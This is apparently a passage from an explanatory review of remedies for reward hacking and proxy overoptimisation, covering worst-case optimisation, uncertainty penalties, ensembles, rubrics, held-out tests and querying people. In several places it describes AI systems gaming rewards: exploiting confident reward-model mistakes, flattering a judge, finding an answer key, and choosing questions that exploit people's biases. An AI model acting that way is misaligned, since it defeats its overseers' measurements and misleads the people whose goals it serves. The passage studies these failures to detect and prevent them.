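The worst-case method improved the worst case in every task but gave a lower true reward in three of the five. Its worst cases are all still below zero, so each policy in the table would do worse than the starting policy under some true reward that fits the assumed correlation. The figures exclude situations that the starting policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything.

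Liu and colleagues got a stronger guarantee by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the proxy. The worst case then rose above zero, to 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the guarantee failed when they let the worst-case reward use features of the true reward that the proxy lacked, such as journey time or political cost. The worst case then fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

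The method also depends heavily on r. In the traffic task, only two of nine settings produced a policy better than the starting one. Liu and colleagues chose the setting with the best worst case, a choice that doesn't require the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler kind of caution to best-of-N selection. Because a reward model may be accurate only on answers like those the language model usually writes, the method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score. An answer that scores 9 with a penalty of 3 then loses to one that scores 8 with a penalty of 0.5. This helps only if the reward model's mistakes occur where its estimates are uncertain, since an answer that exploits a confident mistake gets no penalty.

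### Measuring more

The most direct way to fix an omission is to measure what the proxy left out. In the example of ten hours divided between two tasks, maximising a proxy that counts only the first task gives a true value of 3.16. A manager who can measure the second task could require at least 4 hours on it. Maximising the proxy would then put 6 hours on the first task and 4 on the second, for a true value of 4.45, close to the best possible 4.47. Any requirement between 1 and 9 hours gives a true value of at least 4.0, so the manager doesn't need to know exactly how much each task matters.

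Such requirements can tolerate more error than weights can, but someone still has to know what to require. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A 4-hour requirement is also a new proxy, which a worker could meet by spending 4 idle hours on the second task.

Detailed rubrics have the same strengths and weaknesses. In the earlier rubric for medical advice, an answer with a clear layout and no warning about a dangerous drug interaction scored higher than one with only the warning. Giving zero to any answer without the warning would fix this, but only if the rubric's writer thought of the drug interaction, and every other danger needs its own line. Wahi adds that an AI judge's verdict depends on how it interprets the rubric as well as on what the rubric contains.

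Developers can also use a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and trust an answer only if most of them rate it highly. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members make similar mistakes. For example, if all the models give longer answers higher scores, their agreement is not evidence that longer answers are better.

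Averaging several models helps less when they share errors. In the bell-curve example, if goal and error have equal variance, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average goal value of 1.77. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise this to 2.29. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging five models raises it only to 1.98, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.05.

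Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their chatbot experiment. It raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, while their own method reached 16.32 and the χ² penalty reached 16.51. The ensemble nevertheless had the highest proxy score of the three. One experiment is not enough to show which remedy is best, and developers could combine them. Liu and colleagues suggest using better reward models as the proxy in their own method.

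### Keeping some evidence apart

A measure that nobody optimises can show when a proxy has stopped working. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures overoptimisation by the gap between the optimised reward model's score and that of a held-out reward model. Wahi cautions that this gap depends on the scales of the two scores, so researchers should report both scores as well as the gap. A constant gap may mean only that one model gives higher scores overall.

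New test questions and a new judge reveal different problems. New questions will show whether a system has memorised the old ones, even if the judge stays the same. But they may not show that the system has learned to flatter that judge, which a different judge is more likely to detect.

Held-out evidence also becomes less reliable as developers use it. Suppose 100 versions of a model are equally good, and a held-out test measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The version with the highest score will appear about 5 points better than it is. Developers who use the test to choose a version or decide when to stop are therefore optimising for it, even if they never train on it. Wahi recommends keeping a final set of questions that nobody uses during development.

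Wahi also describes deliberately impossible test items, whose official answers are wrong. A system that reasons normally should fail them, so a pass suggests that the system has found the answer key. A pass could also be a coincidence or the result of a scoring fault, and a system could cheat elsewhere without passing these items.

Held-out tests detect a loss of information but don't supply what is missing. Continuing to question the people whose goal the agent is meant to serve can supply it. Marklund and colleagues propose that, besides receiving continued feedback, the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They have not tested this, but their theorem may explain why timing matters.

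In their simple case with a million colours, a designer who has to write the proxy in advance must supply at least 2.3 million bits for an even chance of a safe result. A designer who can wait until the agent knows which colour it can reach needs only about 2.3 bits. Since 1% of outcomes are safe, asking about reachable outcomes one at a time would take about 100 questions on average to find a safe one.

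These figures assume honest questions and accurate answers. Comments on *All I know is Goodhart* point out that a person's answer is only a measurement of what they value. Repeated questioning can change the answers, and an AI system that chooses the questions could exploit people's biases, which would make the answers another proxy being optimised.

### What each remedy assumes about the true objective

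| Remedy | Extra source of information | Assumption about the true objective |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and quantilisation | Behaviour that people already trust | It rates that behaviour as acceptable and correlates with the proxy there |
| Treating the proxy as evidence | Beliefs about which goals are plausible | It belongs to a set of goals that someone can describe |
| More measurements | New measures, criteria or judges | People can measure the parts that matter, and the judges' errors differ |
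| Independent evidence | Held-out tests and the people themselves | Someone can recognise a good result after seeing it |

Recognising a good result is usually easier than describing it in advance, so the last assumption is often the easiest to meet. It is doubtful when the results are too complex for people to judge, as with the software for a whole electricity grid, or when the first bad result is a disaster. Penalties work better then, because they keep the system close to behaviour whose results are already known, but they also keep it from improving much on those results.

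The remedies can be combined. The χ² penalty and the worst-case method both need a value for the correlation r, and Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it by measuring the true reward for a sample of the starting policy's behaviour. If r is 0.8 and the scores roughly follow bell curves, an estimate from 100 such measurements would typically be within about 0.07 of the true value. But a sample that small would probably not include a rare fault, such as the bug that made the scorer give one answer in 1,000 a huge bonus.
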